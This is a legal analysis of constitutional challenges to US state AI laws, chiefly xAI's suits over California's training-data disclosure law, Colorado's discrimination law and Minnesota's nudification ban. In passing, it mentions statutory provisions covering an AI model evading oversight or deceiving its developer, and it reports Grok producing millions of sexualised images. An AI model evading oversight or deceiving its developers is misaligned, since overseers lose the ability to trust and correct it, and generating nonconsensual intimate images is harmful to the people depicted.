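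Zauderer review grew out of that decision. The stricter Central Hudson test came from the 1980 case about New York's ban on electricity advertisements.

| Element | Zauderer review | Central Hudson test |
|---|---|---|
| Type of speech | Commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial | Commercial, about something lawful, and not misleading |
| The state's interest | Substantial | Substantial |
| Link between the law and the interest | Reasonably related | Directly advances it |
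| Limit on the law | Not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Not more extensive than necessary |

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post the approximate size of their training datasets. Under Zauderer review, the state could defend this requirement by arguing that buyers might reasonably want to know. Under the Central Hudson test, the state would have to show that the figure actually helps buyers and that the requirement is not much broader than necessary, though it would not have to be the least restrictive option.

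If the speech is not commercial, neither test applies and the court normally uses strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. A report rarely fits that definition if a company writes it only because a statute requires it. Judges therefore have to decide whether to stretch the definition to cover these reports, and their decisions have been inconsistent.

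### How courts narrowed the lenient test

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), pregnancy centres that opposed abortion challenged a California law requiring licensed centres to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the requirement, even though the notice was accurate. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the notice did not concern the centres' own services and that abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

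The Court also rejected a second notice, which required unlicensed centres to say they had no licence. Centres had to include it in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, and California had not shown that it would solve a real problem. A true statement can therefore fail Zauderer review because it is controversial or too burdensome. Thomas added that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual disclosures about commercial products, and states now rely heavily on that sentence.

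The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, then began to count scientific disputes as controversies, as well as political ones. California requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals it lists as causes of cancer. One is acrylamide, which forms when people fry potatoes or roast coffee. In 2022 the court upheld a temporary block on new lawsuits to enforce that warning, because scientists disagreed about whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in humans. In 2023 it ruled against the warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller. An international agency had classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. The court also rejected an alternative warning from California that mentioned the disagreement.

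Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI models could cause a catastrophe. But developers write their own reports under the frontier safety laws, whereas in the chemical cases the state wrote the conclusion and made businesses repeat it.

The Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling on California's design code for children is a closer precedent. The code required online companies to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content and how they planned to reduce the risk. The state could demand these reports but not publish them. The court still refused to treat them as commercial speech. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court objected that businesses would have to "opine on and mitigate" the risk. It applied strict scrutiny and kept the reporting requirement on hold.

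A few weeks later, the same court decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a suit by Elon Musk's social media company. California required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The trial judge had allowed the law under Zauderer review, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the company, objecting that the law made it explain its views on politically charged subjects using the state's categories. The court suggested that a state could still make a platform publish its existing terms of service and moderation policies.

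### Decisions that favour disclosure

The Ninth Circuit has also upheld disclosure laws. In 2019 it allowed Berkeley to make phone shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal limits allow. The science was in dispute, but the court thought the warning did not force shops to take sides in a heated political controversy. It also held that Zauderer review can apply to disclosure laws with purposes other than preventing deception.

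In August 2025, in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to explain their prices to a state agency, which publishes the explanations except for confidential trade secrets. The court treated the explanations as commercial speech because they gave buyers information about products on the market, and it found that the law passed the Central Hudson test. The decision helps states because the law requires companies to give reasons as well as numbers.

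Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that supports California against xAI, lists similar decisions elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, and the Fifth Circuit rejected a free speech challenge to a federal rule requiring companies to disclose why they buy back their own shares. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld labels on products that contain mercury.

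California's climate disclosure laws also test whether the government can compel statements about risk. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California declined to suspend the laws during a free speech challenge in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In November 2025, while considering the appeal, the Ninth Circuit paused one of the laws, which requires reports on climate-related financial risk.

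### xAI's case against AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the Central District of California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently stop the attorney general from enforcing it, according to Goodwin (2026).

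xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in January, made the speech claim only as applied to xAI, which avoided *Moody*'s heavy burden for facial challenges. xAI argued that AB 2013 deserved strict scrutiny because the law dictated what developers had to say. It also accused the state of favouring certain viewpoints, since the law exempts some systems used for security, aircraft and national defence, and its legislative history mentions reducing bias. xAI said the law would fail even a milder test, because consumers care how well a model works and only competitors could use details of its training data.

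In its motion, xAI also claimed that forced disclosure of trade secrets takes property without compensation, and that the law is too vague. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and xAI complained that it could not tell whether the state wanted 100 words or 100 pages.

By then, xAI had published a limited disclosure as a precaution but feared California would consider the disclosure inadequate. The state had not tried to enforce the law. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that AB 2013 contains no enforcement provision, so the attorney general would probably have to use California's general law against unfair competition.

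Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order at length. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He rejected the viewpoint argument because the comments about bias came from a labour group that supported the bill, and nothing in the statute was meant to influence what models say.

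Bernal was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he still chose the Central Hudson test, which is harder for California to meet than Zauderer review. He noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used Zauderer review outside cases about misleading advertisements. His order says that xAI had asked for Zauderer review, but xAI's motion never cited the case and called for strict scrutiny.

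California passed this test only provisionally. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the summaries, but he said evidence might later show that they had little value or that the law required more than necessary. He therefore saw a distinct possibility, but not yet a likelihood, that xAI would win.

The other claims failed mainly because xAI gave too few specifics about its own data. Bernal complained about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that he accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. The vagueness claim failed because he thought the law's list of twelve topics made the duty clear enough.

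xAI could fix the first of these weaknesses by telling the court more about its datasets. But a company that says their details are valuable only while secret will be reluctant to do so, even if the court seals the evidence.

### The appeal

xAI filed its opening brief in the Ninth Circuit on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an AI policy group. The company argued that a compelled summary is not commercial speech because it does not propose a transaction and xAI has no economic reason to publish it. It compared AB 2013 to the law in *X Corp.* It tried to distinguish the Oregon ruling on the ground that drug companies report to the government, while AI developers have to address the public.

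California replied that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In a brief supporting the state, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compared the summaries to ingredient labels and argued for Zauderer review. It noted that companies often do not want to publish what the law makes them disclose, just as no food producer wants to advertise saturated fat. The Knight Institute's supporting brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), also favored relaxed review. Because the institute defends free speech, its support makes it harder to present the case as a simple contest between free speech and regulation.

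The comparison between training data and ingredients, which xAI itself made when it argued that its data were trade secrets, is useful to both sides. A food label lists ingredients without giving the recipe, and AB 2013 similarly allows developers to give the number of data points as a range. But the law also requires developers to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned or modified them, which could reveal more of the recipe if the state expected detailed answers.

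The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### How California could win and still lose ground

The appeal concerns only whether Bernal should have suspended AB 2013 while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit could agree with him that xAI described its trade secrets too vaguely and had not yet shown it was likely to win, but disagree with him about the speech test. In that circuit, a published opinion that carefully resolves a relevant legal question binds later panels, even if the court could have decided the case without resolving that question.

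The judges might conclude, for example, that public summaries of training data are not commercial speech but that California should have a chance to justify AB 2013 with evidence. The law would stay in force, and the state could claim a victory. But the trial court would then apply strict scrutiny, which favors xAI, and developers could immediately cite the same opinion against SB 53.

A ruling that endorsed the Central Hudson test would do less damage to disclosure laws. States could still defend disclosure requirements, but they would need evidence that each one works and is not excessive. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that even this test would give companies a stronger basis for suing and might delay laws. Only a clear endorsement of Zauderer review would make most factual disclosures secure. The court could also avoid choosing between these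 two milder tests by holding that AB 2013 probably survives both.

Transformer quotes two of California's supporters who expect the state to win. One of them, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low" but thought a loss for the state could have enormous consequences. His estimate is plausible, given Bernal's order and the Oregon ruling, but it covers only whether xAI wins. A stricter test is more likely than an xAI win, because a court could adopt one and still rule against the company.

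Three weeks after losing in the trial court, xAI pursued the same goal through another case. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, had asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026) lists the case under a new state official's name. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI urged the justices to take the case and cited its own suit as evidence of the harm. It argued that laws compelling disclosure should normally face strict scrutiny, with narrow exceptions.

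The brief's best argument is that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning has no obvious limit. If information becomes commercial speech because buyers might want it, and the state's interest is in informing buyers, nearly every disclosure law will survive a First Amendment challenge. Under that reasoning, a state could make Hermès explain who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' hours. A court that wants to uphold AB 2013 needs to answer this argument, and could do so by limiting the lenient tests to facts a company already has about a product it already sells. That limit would protect most of AB 2013 but not every duty in the frontier safety laws.

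On 22 June, the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear PhRMA's case. The Court makes about a dozen such requests a term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (Morgan 2026), an article from a foundation that usually sides with business. The request does not mean that the Court will take the case. If it does, its decision in a dispute about drug prices could replace whatever test the Ninth Circuit chooses for AB 2013.

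### Facts and judgements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Requiring a company to judge how dangerous its product is makes it express an opinion, which courts protect more strongly than a statement of fact that the company can make without revealing what it thinks. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act only partly follow this advice.

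The last column of the table estimates how exposed each duty is relative to the others, based on precedent as of December 2026.

| Duty | Recipient | What it asks for | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new model | Public | Facts | Low |
| Safety framework | Public | The company's policies on ten required topics | Moderate |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Public | Facts and judgements | High |
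| Reports of critical safety incidents | State | Mostly facts | Low |
| Summaries of risks from internal use (California) | State | Mostly judgements | Moderate |
| Statement of major owners (New York) | State | Facts | Low |

Basic facts such as a model's release date are as ordinary as those on a product label, and even a court sympathetic to xAI would have trouble calling them controversial.

The speech claim against the duty to publish and follow a safety framework is mainly about publication, because the requirement to follow the framework regulates conduct. In *X Corp.*, the court suggested that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, which helps the states. The burden is fairly small, since several large developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them. The laws also allow developers to redact trade secrets. AB 2013 has no similar protection,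 as xAI stressed.

However, a developer may have no policy on one of the ten topics. SB 53 requires it to describe how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. A developer that considers this risk science fiction must still address it, using the state's definition of catastrophic risk. It could compare this requirement to the categories in *X Corp.* The state could reasonably reply that the developer may write that it considers the risk negligible, and that it would be describing its own approach to engineering rather than its views on hate speech. But the developer's objection is serious enough to make the outcome uncertain.

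The duty to disclose summaries of risk assessments is the most exposed to a free speech challenge because the summaries resemble the reports in the children's design code. The states' best argument is that the law requires a company to report what it found when it applied its own framework. If a model helped testers with 12 of 40 dangerous laboratory tasks, that result is a fact, even though the company used judgement to choose the tasks. But a conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable is clearly an opinion.

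The design code also differed because it made companies judge content that children might see, which the Ninth Circuit saw as a step towards censorship. Most of the dangers covered by the frontier safety laws don't involve offensive ideas. But one is that a model will give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, so a developer must decide which answers are too dangerous. The developer can therefore raise at least a partial version of the censorship objection.

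The risk summaries are also less closely connected to commerce than the training data disclosures are. Bernal thought that facts about training data would help people choose a model. Risk summaries would help less with that choice, because an AI-assisted pandemic would endanger a model's customers no more than anyone else. Large businesses might want the summaries before they build products on a model, but this seems to be a secondary reason for the law.

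New York has a better precedent on this point. In 2001, the Second Circuit applied the lenient test to mercury labels and upheld them, even though they were meant to keep mercury out of the environment and so protected everyone rather than just the buyer. New York could argue that a risk summary also protects the public by informing people about a product. The analogy is imperfect because a label saying that a lamp contains mercury states a simple fact, unlike a risk summary. Even so, the RAISE Act's public reporting requirement looks somewhat safer in the Second Circuit than California's nearly identical one does in the Ninth.

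Incident reports mostly cover what happened and when. Businesses already report workplace injuries and data breaches to governments under similar rules. But a developer has to judge whether an event meets the legal definition. In California, for instance, an incident can include a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could challenge that category on its own, but a challenge to the whole reporting requirement would probably fail.

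California requires AI companies to summarize the risks from internal use of their models, but the summaries go only to the state. Confidentiality reduces the burden on companies, since they don't have to alarm their customers, but it does not remove the First Amendment issue. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors, even though the state had promised to keep them private. The reports required by the children's design code were not public either.

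These summaries may also concern models that nobody can buy, which makes them hard to call commercial speech. But xAI's attempt to distinguish the Oregon ruling depends on treating reports to the government more leniently than statements to the public. If the Ninth Circuit accepts that distinction, that would help California defend the confidential reports.

New York requires developers to name their major owners, which is simple factual information, and companies routinely give governments similar information. The state's new oversight office poses a less predictable legal risk. If it used its rule-making power to ask developers for more opinions about danger, a developer could challenge that rule without challenging the statute.

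The choice of test would also affect California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. States can freely punish misleading commercial speech. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. If a court held that developers' statements about catastrophic risk are not commercial speech, California would find it harder to require those statements and to punish false ones.

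## The suits against Colorado's discrimination law and Minnesota's image law

In 2026, xAI challenged Colorado's first AI law and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. Both laws regulated what models do, whereas a disclosure duty leaves a developer free to build its model as it likes. Colorado's legislature replaced its law before any judge ruled on xAI's claims. The Minnesota case has reached the Eighth Circuit, which put that state's law on hold in October.

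### xAI's claims against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, almost twelve weeks before SB 24-205 was due to take effect. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which developers had to take reasonable care to prevent, covered unlawful differences in how a system treated people. It also covered unlawful differences in a system's impact on different groups, which can arise without anyone intending them.

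xAI's main claim was about free speech. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that it would have to retrain its chatbot Grok, add guardrails, or reweight its training data until Grok's answers matched Colorado's view of fairness. It also challenged the law's disclosure duties as compelled speech and invoked users' right to receive information.

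Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date* notes that the complaint cited *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which also concerned a Colorado discrimination law. In that case the Supreme Court held that the state could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the websites would express a message she disagreed with. SB 24-205 applied to systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, so the comparison is weaker than it would be if Colorado had told Grok how to answer questions about affirmative action. A model that ranks loan applicants expresses very little, and a bank cannot escape discrimination law by calling its rejections speech. A court would probably have upheld the duty of care, at least for such tools.

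The vagueness claim looks weaker. xAI argued that the law did not adequately define terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "reasonable care", but the statute did define the first, and judges have applied a reasonable care standard in negligence cases for well over a century.

xAI also argued that the law regulated business outside Colorado, in violation of the dormant Commerce Clause. Its last claim relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits how far states can treat people differently by race or sex. The target was an exemption for systems that widened a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

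### The Justice Department's equal protection theory

On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case. It had never before intervened in a suit over state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department used a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the federal government join private equal protection suits of general public importance. It therefore relied on xAI's equal protection claim, the company's least prominent, which probably explains why it ignored the speech and commerce claims.

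The department's first argument was that Colorado compelled discrimination. If an employer used a model to choose 20 of 200 applicants for interview, and the model picked men at a much higher rate than women, the developer might be liable under SB 24-205 even if the model never considered anyone's sex. The department argued that a developer could protect itself only by measuring results by group and adjusting the model until the gap shrank. With only 20 interviews, each extra woman would take a man's place, so the state would be pushing the developer to treat people differently because of their sex.

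Employers have faced a similar kind of liability under federal law, known as disparate impact, since the Supreme Court recognised it in 1971. The Court allowed it in housing cases in 2015. A developer can also reduce a disparity without sorting people by sex or race, for example by dropping a criterion that disadvantages women and does not predict job performance. Because Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" differences, the state could also have argued that the law mostly required companies to avoid what other laws already prohibited.

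Still, the current Supreme Court might have been receptive to the department's theory. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates did well. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law was consistent with equal protection. Barnes & Thornburg notes that a win for the department could restrict bias rules well beyond Colorado, including federal agencies' rules.

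The second argument was that the diversity exemption authorised discrimination. The Justice Department described it as removing liability for certain discrimination designed to advance diversity. But the exemption removed liability only under SB 24-205, so a company that used it to reject people because of their race would still have broken federal employment law. A court could also have struck down only the exemption, leaving developers with more duties than before.

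### How an unfinished suit affected the law

Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department soon jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because the legislature might replace the law. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered that companies would not face penalties or investigation for violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned injunction motion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

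Accounts differ over whom the agreement not to enforce the law protected. Bloomberg Government describes a general pause, while *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. The narrower account fits the usual rule that such agreements protect only the parties. The difference mattered little in practice, because Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer. Either way, xAI avoided enforcement without having to show that any of its claims was likely to succeed.

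The effort that led to the repeal began before xAI sued. Governor Jared Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes since Polis signed the law in 2024, and Weiser had expressed doubts too. In March 2026, before the suit, Polis released a plan to replace bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with notices. But earlier attempts to rewrite the law had only delayed its effective date, and by 28 April, with two weeks of the session left, nobody had formally introduced a new bill. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

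The suit probably made that outcome easier to reach. In the earlier negotiations, supporters of SB 24-205 could refuse a compromise and wait for the law to take effect. After the pause, refusing would have left them with a law that Colorado was not enforcing, that its attorney general had criticised, and that the federal government was challenging in court. The legislature might well have acted anyway. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original law, predicted in April that a rewrite would pass in time. So the suit clearly led to the pause and perhaps played a smaller part in the repeal.

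The replacement law dropped the general duty of care, so neither xAI's complaint about retraining Grok nor the department's theory of compelled discrimination applies to it in the same way. Chung's order gave xAI 28 days after a new law passed to file an amended complaint or a new motion, if needed. A challenge to the new law would mostly concern notices and records, so it would resemble xAI's case against California's training data law more than its original Colorado suit.

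The suit set no precedent, so another state could enact Colorado's old duty of care next year, and the Justice Department would have to argue its theory again from the start.

### The overbreadth claim in Minnesota

Minnesota's HF 1606 covers a picture or video that shows an intimate part of an identifiable person's body that was not visible in the original, if the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. Most laws on deepfakes penalise the people who make or share them, as Levy and Ortutay (2026) report in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*. Minnesota instead penalises the company that provides the tool, by up to $500,000 each time it lets someone use it to make such a picture or video.

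HF 1606 also imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it did not know about the image and was not careless. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports xAI's objection that liability depends only on whether a user created a covered image. Neither the company's safeguards nor the consent of the person in the picture is a defence.

xAI's complaint raises only the First Amendment. It argues that the law restricts speech because of its content, and that it is overbroad. Under the overbreadth doctrine, a challenger can attack a law that prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech, even if the state could validly punish much of what the law covers. xAI needs that doctrine because it accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes of people who have not consented. Its own policies ban them, and it has sued users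 who made them.

Minnesota's image law takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's criminal code, where the term includes the inner thigh and the breast. xAI therefore argues that the law covers some pictures with no nudity, such as one of a politician in a boxing ring. It also objects that the law has no exceptions for art, journalism, medicine or politics, and prevents adults from altering pictures of themselves.

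In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, is a tool, and that the law regulates what the tool can do rather than anything xAI expresses. The office cites the decisions on DVD decryption and 3D-printed guns. It adds that xAI cannot speak for its users, because the company bans and sues the users whom the law affects.

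The argument about tools has a weakness. Whether a tool breaks the law depends on what the resulting picture shows, so a judge could easily see the law as a rule about content. The conflict of interest is a better point against xAI, but it does not apply to every user. A cartoonist who wants a realistic picture of a shirtless politician shares xAI's interest in striking down the law.

On the law's breadth, Minnesota relies on *Moody*'s test for facial challenges. The state reads the complaint to say that xAI has reported more than 70,000 pieces of suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, but xAI has offered no figures on how much legitimate speech the law would block. The state also argues that people can still take a consensual nude photograph or make satire with ordinary editing software.

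That reply does not fully answer the criticism that the legislature could have written a narrower law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images, partly because the ban covered only images shared without consent and had several exceptions. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the legislature ignored this guidance when it wrote HF 1606. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but turned against the final one, which it thought struck the wrong balance between free speech and the harm to victims.

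### Late filing and the Eighth Circuit

Governor Tim Walz signed Minnesota's image law on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order on 29 July, according to the docket summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Some news reports instead put the filing three days before the law took effect.

xAI lost the first two rulings mainly because of its delay. In his *Order* (2026) of 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect, because xAI's wait of nearly three months suggested that the harm was not immediate. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction for much the same reason. He also found the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt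 to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

Recent cases supported Frank's approach. Minnesota's brief cites a 2026 decision in which the Eighth Circuit held that even a plaintiff with a promising speech claim must separately prove irreparable harm. In February the same court upheld a refusal by Frank's colleague to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The state could also contrast xAI with opponents of a Minnesota ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day as HF 1606. Those opponents had filed all three of their suits by 3 June, early enough for a ruling in July.

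xAI appealed on the day it lost. Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, but the Eighth Circuit did so on 2 October. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had disputed the finding of delay and said that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against such images. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

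An appeals court normally considers a challenger's chance of success before it suspends a law, so the order is a good sign for xAI, and a surprising one given the court's February decision. But the order sets no precedent, and the judges may simply have thought a three-month delay was tolerable when the possible fines were so large.

### What a company must know to be liable

Jeff Kosseff, a lawyer and scholar of online speech, suggests in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026) that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The question matters to every developer because none can check each output before a user sees it.

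The most useful precedent is *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books, even if they did not know what was in them. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because a cautious seller would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books he had not. The Court later applied similar reasoning to civil cases, holding in 1974 that states could not impose defamation liability without fault.

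The table shows how different standards might apply to an image that a user makes with Grok Imagine.

| Standard | When xAI would be liable |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, as in HF 1606 | Whenever a user manages to make a covered image |
| Negligence | If a reasonable company would have had better safeguards |
| Recklessness | If xAI knew of a serious risk of such images and disregarded it |
| Knowledge | If xAI knew that a user was making the image and allowed it |

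xAI can argue that strict liability has the effect the Court feared in *Smith*. It told Frank that it would have to restrict its editing features if the law took effect, and eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that it did change the product in Minnesota. If those restrictions also stopped people from making lawful pictures, the comparison with the cautious bookseller is a good one.

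Minnesota can reply that a bookseller does not write the books, whereas Grok Imagine produces the picture. xAI also admits that it can selectively turn off this kind of editing, which is much easier than reading every book in a shop. Strict liability is ordinary for defective products, so if the Eighth Circuit treats Grok Imagine as a product with a dangerous feature, *Smith* may not apply. A speaker on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) pointed out that the law is also unsettled on whether the company, the user or the recipient holds the speech rights in AI output. The Eighth Circuit may need to answer that question first.

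A fault requirement would have a limited effect on the frontier safety laws, which mainly penalise a developer for its own failure to report or to follow its framework. It could matter much more for a future law that made developers liable for any catastrophe their models contributed to, however careful they had been. If the model contributed by giving someone information, the developer would cite a ruling in xAI's favour.

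The Eighth Circuit could easily avoid the issue, though, because the appeal concerns Frank's decision about delay and harm, and he never reached the speech claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that the court declined to give guidance on the merits in the election deepfake case. This appeal is probably less likely than not to produce a rule about state of mind, though a later one in the same case might.

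### Whether xAI has a campaign

Colorado's law was a good target by the standards of earlier campaigns. Like Idaho's preference for male estate administrators, it was hard to defend, and even the officials responsible for it had doubts. The state did not yet have victims whose harm it could describe in court, and xAI sued early enough to get a ruling in time. But a law with so few defenders is also easy to withdraw, which makes it a risky target for anyone who wants a precedent.

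Minnesota's law was a much worse choice for a challenge than Colorado's. Minnesota's legislature had passed it by 197 votes to 1. Researchers estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Three women testified for the bill after an acquaintance used such technology on their photographs. A planner like Robert Levy, who screened dozens of plaintiffs for *Heller*, would have looked for a medical illustrator or a small photo-editing company as the plaintiff instead.

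The timing was also poor. Elon Musk's companies had a particular reason to notice the February ruling against late challengers of Minnesota's election deepfake law, because his social media company, X, had challenged that law in April 2025, as MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) reported. xAI had little choice of court in either case, since a challenge to a state official's enforcement of a state law usually has to begin in that state.

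These weaknesses support the simpler explanation that xAI sues when a law threatens one of its products. Grok Imagine is the kind of tool that Minnesota wanted to restrict. Children and their families have also sued xAI for damages over images made with Grok, and according to Minnesota's brief, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims. A ruling that liability requires knowledge could help xAI in those suits, whether or not it helped the rest of the industry. xAI also accepted a pause in Colorado that made a precedent less likely, which makes sense if the company mainly wants to avoid regulation.

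The choice of lawyers is weaker evidence. xAI used Clement & Murphy, a firm known for Supreme Court work, in California and Wheeler Trigg O'Donnell, a Denver firm, in Colorado. A coordinated campaign might also hire different firms in different states.

xAI sometimes goes beyond defending its products. It asked the Supreme Court to take a case about drug prices, in which it had no direct stake, because it wanted a stricter test for disclosure laws. It also repeats across its suits the argument that states are controlling expression when they regulate models. xAI is probably a repeat player with a consistent view of the law but no careful plan for the order of its cases. The results may also affect other developers. OpenAI and Google are not parties to the Minnesota suit, but an Eighth Circuit ruling that image generators are tools rather than speech would apply to theirs as well.

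## Interstate commerce claims against state AI laws

xAI's Colorado complaint also accused the state of regulating business outside its borders. A claim of this kind does not depend on whether a model or a safety report counts as speech, so developers could use it against duties that the First Amendment may not reach, such as an order to install a shutdown control. No court appears to have ruled on one in a case about an AI law, since Colorado's repeal came first and neither the ruling on California's training-data law nor the Minnesota suit involved such a claim.

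### Three limits on the states

Judges have enforced the dormant Commerce Clause, the limits on states that they infer from Congress's power over interstate trade, in three ways.

The best-established rule forbids discrimination, which means a state can't favour its own businesses over those of other states. Bullock (2025) argues in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that an AI law which burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones would probably be unconstitutional. None of the main state AI laws does this. Even Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) accept in *The Evidence Gap* that states rarely write AI laws that way, though they work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that thinks many of those laws go too far.

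A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still be struck down if it burdens interstate trade too heavily. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes inside the state. The company already packed them just across the border in California and would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, holding that such a law is invalid if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Lawyers call this test Pike balancing.

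The third limit, extraterritoriality, concerns laws that control business in other states. In 1989 the Court struck down a Connecticut law that made beer shippers affirm that their prices in the state were no higher than in neighbouring states. Under that law, a brewer had to consider its Connecticut prices before offering a discount in Massachusetts.

### What the justices decided about pork

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from pigs that lacked room to lie down, stand up and turn around, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, but they argued that the price cases, including the one about beer, had created an "almost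 per se" rule against state laws that control commerce in other states.

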